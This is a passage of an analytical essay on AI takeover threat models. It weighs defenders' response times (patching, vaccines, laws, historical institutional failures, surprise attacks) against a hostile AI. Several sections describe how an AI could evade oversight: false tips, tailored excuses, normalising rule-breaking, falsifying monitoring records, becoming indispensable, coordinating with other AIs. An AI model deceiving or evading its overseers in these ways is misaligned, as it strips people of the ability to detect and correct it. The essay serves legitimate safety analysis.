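- **87 days** is the median for flaws in use by attackers in a study by the credit-rating company Moody's, which counts from the day the flaw became public. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, adds that other flaws took 107 days.

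Much of the gap comes from what each study measures. A company can patch a flaw on one machine long before it has patched every machine, and a flaw may be public for weeks before a scan finds it.

A short median can also hide a lot of unprotected machines. The median describes only the middle case, so it would still be nine days if owners never repaired the slower half at all. Suppose instead that every open flaw had the same chance of repair each day. With a median of nine days, half would remain open after nine days, a quarter after 18 and about 12 percent after 28. In Qualys's data 35 percent were still open 28 days after CISA listed them, and 9 percent looked likely to stay open indefinitely. (The comparison is rough, because the nine days run from the scan and the 28 from the listing.)

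That last 9 percent is about 47 million cases, where a case is one flaw on one machine. An attacker can keep using an old tactic on machines like these, as Conficker did.

Defenders closed more flaws than ever in 2025, but the number of cases involving flaws on CISA's list had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Organisations patched flaws before CISA listed them 64 million times in 2025, almost a third more than in 2024, yet these early patches fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent of all cases. Verizon's report suggests that this pace may be close to a "speed of light" for any process in which people have to sort the warnings, approve each change and wait for a suitable time to make it. Qualys, which supplied the counts, sells tools that automate this work and so has an interest in that conclusion, though the counts don't depend on it.

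### Epidemics

SARS and Covid-19 came from related viruses 17 years apart, and scientists completed the early stages of the response much faster the second time. The table shows days since the first known case, which was on 16 November 2002 for SARS and around 8 December 2019 for Covid-19.

| Step | SARS | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Local officials announce the outbreak | 87 | 23 |
| Scientists identify the virus | 128 | 30 |
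| Scientists publish its genetic sequence | 147 | 34 |
| First leading vaccine design is ready | – | 36 |
| A regulator authorises a vaccine after a full-scale trial | Never | 360 |
| Half the world's people have had a dose | Never | About 700 |

Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence came out. Designing it instantly would have shortened the 700 days by 0.3 percent. Testing and approval took most of the first year, and making and distributing the doses took most of the second. Distribution also had a long tail. By November 2021, half the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in twenty people in low-income countries had.

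Health workers ended the SARS outbreak without a vaccine, by isolating the sick and quarantining their contacts. It was over by 5 July 2003, day 231 of the outbreak. These very old methods worked because people with SARS mostly became infectious after they were visibly ill. Covid-19 often spread from people who felt well, so isolating the sick did much less. Similarly, a defence that people already have and know how to use can be useless against a hidden attacker.

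In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. For Covid-19, counting from the publication of the virus's genome sequence, a vaccine would have been ready by 20 April 2020 instead of 2 December. If distribution had then taken just as long as it did, half the world would have had a dose after about 475 days instead of 700, a reduction of about a third.

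### New laws

Lawmakers often learn of a new harm quickly and then take years to decide how to respond, but a regulator can act faster when an existing law applies. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI-generated voices.

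Institutions took far longer to respond to fake sexual images. In late 2017 people began using AI to put women's faces into pornographic videos, and journalists reported it within weeks. Virginia extended an existing law to cover such images in July 2019, but Congress didn't make publishing them a federal crime until May 2025, about seven and a half years after they appeared. Websites then had another year to set up a way for victims to get them removed.

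Two cases can't establish an average, but they suggest that officials can act in weeks if an old rule fits the new harm and may need years if they have to write one. Existing laws would cover an AI whose methods looked like ordinary fraud or hacking, but regulators might have no rule to apply to one that gained influence legally, as Agent-5 does by lobbying in *AI 2027*.

### What AI has done to both sides' speed

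AI has made it much faster to find flaws. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Attackers used 141 newly disclosed flaws in those eight months, about two-thirds more per month than in 2025, when they used 127 all year.

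Attackers seem to gain most from flaws that defenders have already found. When a software company patches a program, anyone can compare the old and new versions, see which lines changed and work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. People have long done this by hand, and language models make it quicker and cheaper. Attackers may not even need the patch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw after he told them only roughly what it was about. Open-source programmers usually keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, but this stops working if a rumour is enough for attackers to find the flaw.

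*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's article that draws on the security company GreyNoise, describes a campaign that began on 31 August 2026. One person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote attacks on two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and they eventually reached 395 in 48 countries.

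The agents ran on a cheap model whose weights anyone can download. The flaws had been public for four days, so the model's training almost certainly didn't cover them, and the agents must have learned the details during the operation. In the earlier calculation of rounds, a frozen attacker's stock of tactics could only shrink. But if a model can turn a public warning into a working attack, defenders add to that stock every time they publish a flaw, and they now publish more than 10,000 a month.

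Defenders have also had successes with AI. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In May 2026 The Next Web reported that Google had discovered a criminal group's AI-built attack on an unknown flaw and prevented a planned mass break-in by alerting the software's maker. Until the summer, defenders appeared to be gaining more from AI than attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a researcher at the company VulnCheck who thought that AI was helping people look for flaws more than exploit them.

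However, defenders took longer to install patches than to find and fix flaws in the code. If a patch takes 45 minutes to write and 43 days to install everywhere, writing it instantly saves less than 0.1% of the total time. Finding more flaws can even slow the response, because somebody has to check every report. Some programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, including one for the widely used tool cURL, have closed because of the backlog, according to the Center for Internet Security. Verizon's researchers blame the recent rise in break-ins through software flaws more on slow patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Kutscher did not consider AI the direct cause of 2025's breaches either, though both judgements came before the August campaign.

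Attackers have few approvals to wait for, so AI speeds up nearly all of their work. It could do the same for defenders if they let software install patches without human approval, but a bad patch could then break thousands of machines before anyone reviewed it.

### Buterin's argument that defenders will have strong AI too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cure ageing and build factories across the prairies by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

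His main example is a germ weapon. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number down to one or less, and the outbreak would stop growing. Nobody has measured these reductions in combination. Still, air filters, unlike vaccines, work before anyone has identified the germ, so defenders don't need time to detect or understand the attack before the filters help.

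Buterin expects software to favour defenders in the end. A developer with a good enough AI could find every serious flaw before releasing a program, leaving attackers nothing to exploit. He also wants people to have their own AI, loyal to them, to check what they read and guard against persuasion. He doesn't promise complete safety, but an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack with a good chance of partly failing.

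He also names three conditions: the hostile AI must not control all physical security, must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and must not control public information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, doubts that a friendly AI would be close enough behind the attacker's. He thinks that defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months (*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo 2025). Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months matters little if new physical equipment takes years to build and install. Davidson's point is good if the attacker also needs factories or robots. It is much weaker for hacking, where the August campaign reached its first victim within an afternoon of starting.

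A frozen attacker's lead also shrinks as other models improve, even if nobody studies the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten. With a gap that short, defenders in the second half of a one-year campaign could download a model about as good at hacking as the attacker. The attacker would have to win before then, improve itself or stop other people from releasing better models. Kokotajlo expects the last of these, and imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their rivals in 2028.

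Abram Demski, another participant, objected that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs are working together, so the defenders would be asking the attacker to build their defences, and it could build them badly. Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence, asking human experts for theirs, and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo answered that a gap in the list would not convince enough people, because there would always be an innocent explanation. A company with several independently trained AIs could also compare their lists, but Lukas Finnveden warned that untrustworthy AIs might cooperate with each other against people.

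People have a mixed record of building defences in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that they don't, and asked why nobody had built an AI, before chatbots did any harm, to talk people out of delusions the chatbots had encouraged. But researchers had worked on the technology behind the Covid-19 vaccines for years before the pandemic, so the design took two days. Owners also installed 64 million patches in 2025 before CISA listed the flaws. However, that was about an eighth of the patches they needed, and Buterin's plan would require air filters and tests in most of the world's buildings before the attack came.

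### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they want to know how trials could become faster without becoming unsafe. They also expect very capable models to be widely available, so they consider it risky to rely only on training AIs to behave well or on keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

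Institutional delays are partly reassuring about takeover, because an AI that needs factories, permits or the cooperation of officials has to wait for them. But the same delays also slow the defenders. A new drug must go through trials before doctors can use it against a germ weapon, while the attacker needs no approval to release the germ.

Resilience helps because people can do the slow work of building it before an attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson's 2026 paper for RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another, a failure can spread before anyone understands it. Spare capacity and looser connections give people time to find out what has gone wrong. Jackson is mainly concerned with the harm from frequent AI accidents, but extra time would be just as useful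 against a deliberate attack.

Backups let a company restore its files and resume work without first learning how an intruder got in, but only if the backups survive the attack. Ransom gangs noticed this, and in 2025 Mandiant saw them attack the backups as well. It now advises companies to keep copies that nobody can alter, separate from the main login system. A frozen model could have learned about backups in training and planned from the start to destroy them, so these copies would have to be in place before its attack began.

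## Why do some institutions fail to adapt?

Some institutions have good evidence of an attack or a fault for months or years and still do not respond. Somebody has noticed the problem, but the institution is slow to decide what the evidence means. Four well-documented failures range from a faulty American torpedo, which involved no enemy deception, to the German navy's trust in a cipher that its enemies were reading.

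### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its submarines relied on the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three serious faults. It ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the charge underneath a ship but often did so too early. Its contact exploder often failed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely.

Within weeks, submarine crews saw that their attacks were failing. By June 1942 they had fired more than 800 torpedoes with very little success (Cox, 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*). The navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the torpedo, blamed the captains. According to Defense Media Network, this stopped the complaints at first.

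The Bureau's test records showed torpedoes running at the right depth. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, F. J. Milford explains why the records were wrong. The torpedo's depth control measured water pressure, which rises with depth. But water flowing past a moving torpedo presses less on parts of its tail than still water would, so the control registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo deeper. This error grows with the square of the speed, so it is almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. The Bureau's test station checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, at a spot where the reading was too low by nearly the same amount, so the two instruments agreed. Testing the recorder in still water could not reveal the problem.

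In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Australia, had his crews fire torpedoes through fishing nets. The holes showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance criticised the method and acknowledged a ten-foot error only in August, after the head of the navy intervened.

Correcting the depth exposed the next fault, which was that some torpedoes exploded early. Captains put the share at about 10 percent, while the Bureau counted no more than 2 percent. Some captains secretly switched off the magnetic exploder and then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify how many torpedoes they had used, which made the Bureau's information worse. The Pacific command ordered the magnetic exploders switched off in June 1943. Around that time, an official report listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots,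 according to the Bureau's history, *Torpedoes*. In July the captain of the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one tanker, most of which hit without exploding, and brought his one remaining torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood's staff fired more torpedoes at a cliff, found the faulty part and had a remedy by September, 21 months into the war.

The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* defends the Bureau by citing improved exploders that the Bureau developed during the war and kept secret for decades. Those exploders show that the Bureau was working on the problem, but they don't explain why it took eight months to accept an error that a few shots through a net could reveal.

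### Aum Shinrikyo

On 27 June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring hundreds. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* explains that their targets were three judges in a case against the cult, so the court had a record of a group with a motive. The police instead suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and kept chemicals at home, although his wife was among the worst injured.

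Police in a different prefecture, where the cult had its main compound, had other evidence. Neighbours had complained of foul smells, and late in 1994 investigators found chemical traces of sarin in the soil nearby. A national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. Police were also wary of acting against a registered religious group, because Japanese law strongly protected such groups.

By March the Tokyo police were preparing to raid the cult and had received protective gear from the military. Before they could act, cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 12 people by the first count. The police began their raids within 48 hours. They had identified the right group, but the raids came almost nine months after Matsumoto and a few days too late to prevent the subway attack.

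### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying early investors with later investors' deposits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received six substantial complaints about him between 1992 and 2008. The analyst Harry Markopolos submitted one of them in three versions, and the 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, told the Senate Banking Committee that the agency had carried out two investigations and three examinations (*Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure*, 2010). The SEC never confirmed with an independent body that Madoff's trades had taken place.

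SEC examiners could have exposed Madoff's fraud with one letter. They drafted a request for independent trading records but did not send it, because they thought the records would take too long to read. There would have been very little to read, since Madoff was not making the trades he claimed to make. On another occasion, a firm that he claimed to use reported no activity in his account, and the official who learned this did not tell the examiners.

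Madoff also sat with junior SEC examiners for hours a day, told them he was on the shortlist to head the agency, and steered them towards front-running, a lesser offence in which a broker trades ahead of clients' orders. In May 2006 he attributed his returns to his "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. Two SEC offices once examined him at the same time without knowing about each other. When one team was about to confront him with inconsistencies, he embarrassed them by saying he had already given the information to their colleagues.

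The SEC never discovered the fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when the financial crisis led his clients to ask for more money than he had.

### Enigma

The German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. Its settings, known as the key, changed regularly. An enemy could read the messages by stealing the key or by working it out from the encrypted messages. The German navy repeatedly took precautions against theft but dismissed the possibility that an enemy could work out the key.

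German army codebreakers had proof in 1939 that Polish mathematicians had read Enigma messages before the war. Little of this reached other offices, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency. The army officer who held the captured papers disliked his counterpart at the high command and would not show them to him. The army probably never told the navy about the decoded messages.

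By early 1943 Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German navy and its U-boats, was suspicious because convoys kept avoiding his submarines. The head of naval intelligence investigated and concluded, as he had in 1941, that the Enigma cipher was still secure. His reasons, according to an account on the history site Weapons and Warfare, were that the Allies seemed to have other sources. Allied reports of U-boat positions attributed them to direction-finding, which locates a radio from its signals. Documents taken from a French Resistance agent explained how the Allies knew when U-boats left port. A new kind of radar, found in a crashed British bomber, could explain much of the rest.

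The Allies helped make these explanations believable. They usually sent an aircraft to "discover" a U-boat before attacking it, so the crew would think the aircraft had revealed their position. But they did not always do this, and in early August 1943 Allied forces turned up at every place where U-boats had arranged to meet.

That same month a German agent reported that a source in the US Navy Department had said the Allies were reading all orders to U-boats. The German navy's security department answered that continuous reading was out of the question, according to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014). It suspected that the Allies had taken a key from a sunken U-boat, and ordered every ship to alter its settings using a secret codeword. A wartime Allied study shows that this defence was weak. Someone with a stolen key would have had to try at most 208 combinations, from 8 changes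 to the order of the machine's wheels and 26 to its plug connections. A completely unknown key had 336 possible wheel orders and 140 million million sets of plug connections. The codeword made little difference to the Allies, who were working out unknown keys anyway.

In late 1944 a naval analyst, Hans-Joachim Frowein, showed that an enemy could solve the U-boats' Enigma by correctly guessing 25 letters of a message. By then the navy had begun giving each U-boat its own key, mainly to limit the damage from theft. This also worked well against codebreaking, and the British solved only three of these keys, for brief periods. So defenders can sometimes find a good countermeasure without understanding the attack. The change came too late to affect the war's outcome, and even after the war, senior German codebreakers thought Enigma was unbreakable.

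### Which of these failures could an AI cause?

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor gave the best-known explanation of such failures. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals that an attack was coming but could not pick them out from the noise, the irrelevant and contradictory reports that arrived with them. Noise can arise by accident, as when captains' misses and faulty torpedoes looked the same in the Bureau's statistics. An AI could easily add more by sending investigators thousands of plausible false tips.

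Splitting evidence between offices makes it much harder to tell real warnings from noise. Suppose the odds that a firm is a fraud are 1 to 1,000, and a serious complaint is five times as likely about a fraud as about an honest firm. One complaint raises the odds to only 5 to 1,000. Six independent complaints multiply the odds by 5⁶, or 15,625, which makes the probability of fraud about 94 percent. But if six offices each see only one of these complaints, each can reasonably set it aside. Institutions divide information like this for ordinary reasons such as secrecy, rivalry and workload. An AI would not need to cause the division, though it could maintain it if it handled the offices' messages.

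Innocent explanations weaken the evidence further. If Madoff's answers made each complaint seem only twice as likely about a fraud as about an honest firm, all six together would multiply the odds of fraud by just 64, and its probability would be about 6 percent. None of the explanations has to be very convincing. Investigators can protect themselves by asking how likely it is that all the explanations are true, but someone needs the whole list to do that. An AI could deliberately give such explanations on a larger scale than Madoff. He could talk to only a few examiners at a time, while copies of a model could give every official a patient explanation suited to what that official already knew.

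The institution itself creates most of the difficulty of admitting a mistake. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the magnetic exploder, kept his submarines using it for months after Lockwood's had stopped. When he gave in, he wrote in his diary, "We are licked." An AI could make mistakes harder to admit by making itself useful. If hospitals, banks and the army all depended on a model, officials who concluded that it was hostile would have to shut down much of what they were responsible for.

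The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another mechanism in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. This could happen with AI without anyone planning it, since developers already see agents cheat on tasks, usually without terrible consequences. A hostile AI could also encourage it by breaking small rules harmlessly until people stopped investigating.

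A frozen model could use all these methods, because they are old and well described in books. It might not need many of them. Madoff had essentially one tactic, and it kept working for more than 16 years after the first complaint. But he had to remember what he had told each examiner, so a model would need notes to keep its stories consistent.

### Are these cases typical?

These cases are famous because they went so badly, so they are poor evidence of how often institutions fail. A fraud that an examiner catches in its first year does not lead to a Senate hearing. Institutions usually respond much faster, as they do to most computer break-ins. Even the same problem can have different outcomes. The British navy had trouble with magnetic exploders too, but it quickly abandoned them.

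The list is also biased in the other direction, because it cannot include deceptions that nobody discovered. The public learned about Enigma only because the winners revealed the secret, almost 30 years after the war.

In December 1942 the British learned from decoded Enigma messages that Germany was reading their main convoy cipher. They had proof from the enemy's own messages, which the German navy never got, yet they did not replace the cipher until June 1943. Clear evidence shortened the argument about what was wrong, but people still had to print and distribute new code books.

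### Could a takeover stay deniable to the end?

Three of the four institutions acted quickly once the evidence was overwhelming. The Tokyo police took two days, the US authorities arrested Madoff the day after he confessed to his sons, and Lockwood's staff had a remedy about two months after the *Tinosa*'s attack. An AI that relied on excuses would therefore have to keep the evidence from becoming overwhelming, or at least delay that until people could no longer respond.

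It would be difficult for an AI to prevent human adaptation altogether. A takeover is against people's will, so at some point they will probably give an order that the AI does not obey. Madoff's scheme similarly lasted only until too many clients wanted their money back. Hidden advantages also tend to need visible resources. The Allies kept their codebreaking secret throughout the war, but they still needed ships and aircraft to sink U-boats, which the Germans could see and fight.

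AIs could more plausibly delay the moment when defenders recognize an attack. In *AI 2027*, people lose control long before the killing starts. Officials hand over power because the AIs are useful, so each step has an innocent explanation that may even be true. Defenders would then never face an obvious attack while they could still stop it.

Investigators would need evidence that the AI could not alter. Madoff could forge his customers' statements, but not the records of the independent organisations that process trades. An AI that ran both a company's computers and the software monitoring them might be able to falsify the records of both. Investigators would then have to check those records against something outside the AI's control, such as an electricity company's own meter readings for a data centre.

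## Can speed and surprise make adaptation unnecessary?

Investigators with records that an AI can't alter still need time to read them. If an attacker finishes before the defenders can respond, it makes no difference what either side could have learned. Let A be the time from the first sign that defenders could notice to the end of the decisive act. The attacker needs no new skills on the way if

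A < detection + understanding + decision + action

The right-hand side is the defenders' total response time.

On 11 September 2001, airline passengers adapted to the hijackers' plan within 71 minutes of the first impact. Airlines had long taught crews to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted to land somewhere and bargain. The first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46, the second hit it 17 minutes later, and a third hit the Pentagon 51 minutes after the first. United Airlines Flight 93 had taken off late, and the hijackers did not seize it until 9:28. Its passengers phoned their families, heard about the other planes, took a vote and attacked the hijackers at 9:57. The plane crashed six minutes later, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, killing everyone on board. The hijackers' plan had worked for the three planes that hit within 51 minutes, but the fourth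 would have reached Washington about 97 minutes after the first impact.

Speed alone does not make a victory last. If the defenders can reverse the result, or the survivors can rebuild their forces, the attacker has won only the first stage of a campaign and then faces people who have seen how it fights.

### Attacks that won before the defenders recovered

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli jets flew low over the Mediterranean and attacked Egypt's airfields. In about three hours they destroyed around 300 aircraft, most of Egypt's air force, nearly all on the ground. A Jordanian radar station detected the planes and sent a warning, but Egyptian officers could not read it because Egypt had changed its codes the day before. Egypt's military commander was in the air at the time, and his anti-aircraft crews had orders not to fire in case they hit him. Without air cover, the Egyptian army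 in Sinai collapsed, and the war was over in six days.

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 took six weeks, so the French had time to learn. The attack began on 10 May. German tanks came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied divisions in Belgium. French airmen had seen the columns in the hills, but their commanders did not believe the main attack was coming that way, and the French supreme commander's headquarters had no radio.

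His replacement, Maxime Weygand, found a partial countermeasure. In June his troops turned villages into strongpoints that could hold out after tanks had driven past them, and the Germans lost more men per day than they had in May. But the French had already lost most of the forces they needed for this defence. Weygand had only about half as many divisions as the Germans, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

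The Incas had years to adapt, and they lost too. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo describes how Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, when it was suffering from a plague and a civil war. Pizarro invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, ambushed his attendants and took him hostage. The much larger Inca army nearby backed away, probably because an attack would have endangered the emperor's life. Pizarro then gave orders through Atahualpa for months.

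By 1536 the Incas had learned a lot about fighting cavalry. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a revolt. His soldiers threw weighted cords that tangled the horses' legs, dug pits, flooded fields to bog the horses down, and rolled boulders onto riders in narrow gorges. They wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But cavalry still beat them on flat ground, and they could not retake the capital, Cuzco, where the Spanish had local allies. Manco's followers grew discouraged, and he retreated to the mountains. The Spanish did not conquer the last Inca refuge until 1572.

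Pizarro's success at Cajamarca fits the speed condition well, but his later success doesn't. The ambush was over within hours and largely repeated Hernán Cortés's capture of the Aztec emperor in Mexico. A frozen model could know such a precedent from its training. The Spanish then spent 40 years dealing with rebellions, rival claimants and infighting, and had to learn about local politics as they went.

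### Coups

The leaders of a coup can win without defeating the army, because most of it may never fight. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana and describes a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, often by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won.

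Suppose an officer gains equally from backing the winner, whichever side that is. The officer should join the coup if its chance of success seems above 50 percent. If every officer thinks the chance is 45 percent, none joins and the coup fails. A convincing broadcast that raises everyone's estimate to 55 percent makes them all join, and the coup succeeds. Speed helps because it leaves the government no time to make a competing announcement.

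Spain's government had just enough time to respond to the coup attempt of 23 February 1981. Officers stormed the parliament and took its members and the cabinet hostage. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and, about seven hours after the attack began, appeared on television in uniform to condemn it. The plotters surrendered the next day. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Plotters therefore succeed only about half the time, even though they choose when to strike.

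An AI could exploit the same kind of coordination among people, or among other AIs. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* describes how one AI's open bid for power could lead others to join in, hoping for a share of the spoils, even if they had never communicated. This would be hard to stop if companies and armies already relied on those AIs to guard against each other. A coup also leaves power stations and factories running, unlike a more destructive attack. But its leader has to keep the officers' support afterwards, and officers who changed sides because they expected the coup to succeed can change sides again.

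### Surprise attacks that did not settle the matter

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 lasted less than two hours and hit all eight American battleships in the harbour, six of which later returned to service. The Pacific Fleet's aircraft carriers were elsewhere, and the attackers left the fuel tanks and repair yards largely alone. Without its battleships, the US Navy had to rely on carriers, which proved more useful in that war. Six months after the attack, American carrier aircraft sank four of the six Japanese carriers that had launched it. Despite the surprise, Japan lost to an opponent that had far more industry and plenty of time to use it.

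Egypt recovered from the 1967 attack in a similar way. It built concrete shelters for its aircraft and a dense network of anti-aircraft missiles, and on 6 October 1973 it joined Syria in a surprise attack on Israel. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal within hours, and soldiers with portable missiles destroyed many of the Israeli tanks sent against them. Israeli crews learned to watch for the soldiers guiding the missiles and fire at them, and commanders brought up more infantry and artillery. Ten days into the war, Israeli forces crossed the canal themselves, and by the end they had surrounded an Egyptian army. Egypt still gained from the war, which led to talks that eventually returned Sinai.

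In February 2022 Russia tried to take Kyiv in a few days. The United States had publicly predicted an invasion, and Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air-defence units shortly before the first missiles hit. On the first day, Russian helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, so that transport planes could bring in more. Ukrainian forces shelled the runway and counterattacked, and the planes did not land. Russia withdrew from the area around Kyiv about five weeks later, and the longer war of jammers and drones followed.

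In all three cases the defenders kept enough forces, territory or industry to keep fighting. Surprise let the attackers choose how the fighting began, but their plans for what came next depended on guesses about how the defenders would react.

### Yudkowsky's simultaneous strike

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superior AI would leave nobody alive to react. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, which mails back the proteins they encode. The AI then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory that builds machines the size of bacteria. These machines run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. They spread around the world, enter people's bloodstreams, and kill everyone "within the same second" when a timer runs out.

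Yudkowsky offers this method as a lower bound on what a sufficiently intelligent AI could do, not as a prediction. He also expects such an AI to stay hidden while it improves its odds, and to act only when further waiting would gain it almost nothing. If he is right, A is close to zero, because defenders see nothing before the end. An AI that strikes everyone at once also leaves no later victims who could learn from earlier ones, as the passengers of United 93 did.

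Every part of a simultaneous attack has to work the first time. Suppose an attack must disable 50 separate sites at once and has a 99 percent chance at each. If the chances are independent, it succeeds everywhere with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If the attacker could try once more at each site where it failed, with the same odds, that probability would rise to about 99.5 percent. But the chances may not be independent. If the attacker used identical machines, they would tend to work everywhere or fail everywhere, so a single unnoticed flaw could make the attack fail at every site.

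AI Impacts also published a reply to Yudkowsky arguing that an AI that killed everyone could doom itself. People run the power grid, and the chips that AI models run on last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains, and much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI could learn to do all this with robots, but it would have to test those skills before relying on them, and a chip factory is much harder to hide than a thought. A commenter answered that the post never seriously considers how an AI could get around these obstacles, and Yudkowsky's microscopic factory would, if it worked, remove the need for the human supply chain.

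An AI could also take power and leave people alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* rejects the view that everyone would almost certainly die if misaligned AIs took over. Survivors could organise, study the AI and look for weaknesses, so people would have another chance to adapt. Whether adapting would help them depends on what the AI controls by then. Manco's soldiers had good countermeasures, but the Spanish held the capital and could bring in more men by sea.

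### Does long-range planning help much?

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that an attacker doesn't need overwhelming strength. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he was attacking the Aztec capital with up to 200,000 local allies. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology combined with experience of conquest, which their opponents mostly lacked.

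The main objection, from a commenter named Matthew Barnett, was about disease. He argued that smallpox had wrecked the Aztec and Inca states, and that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to such diseases, until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo replied that plague played no part in Afonso's success. Even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 percent, an opponent 10,000 times stronger than the invaders would still have been 1,000 times stronger. On Barnett's side, a state that loses that many people may lose its ability to organise at all. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

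The conquests are better evidence that a small force can win than that it can win without adapting. Cortés fled the Aztec capital in 1520 with heavy losses, found new allies and came back with boats. Kokotajlo says that the conquistadors picked up important details on the way and were good at improvising. He expects a superhuman AI to be good at this too, but his precedents involve an ability that a frozen model may lack.

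Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that an AI would be much better than people at long-range strategy. They compare it to weather forecasting, where powerful computers beat simple rules over several days but lose most of their advantage over longer periods. Small errors grow until even the best forecaster can do no better than a rule of thumb. If, for example, errors in predicting a political struggle doubled every month, cutting the initial error to a tenth would extend useful prediction by only 3.3 months (log₂ 10), and cutting it to a thousandth would extend it by about ten.

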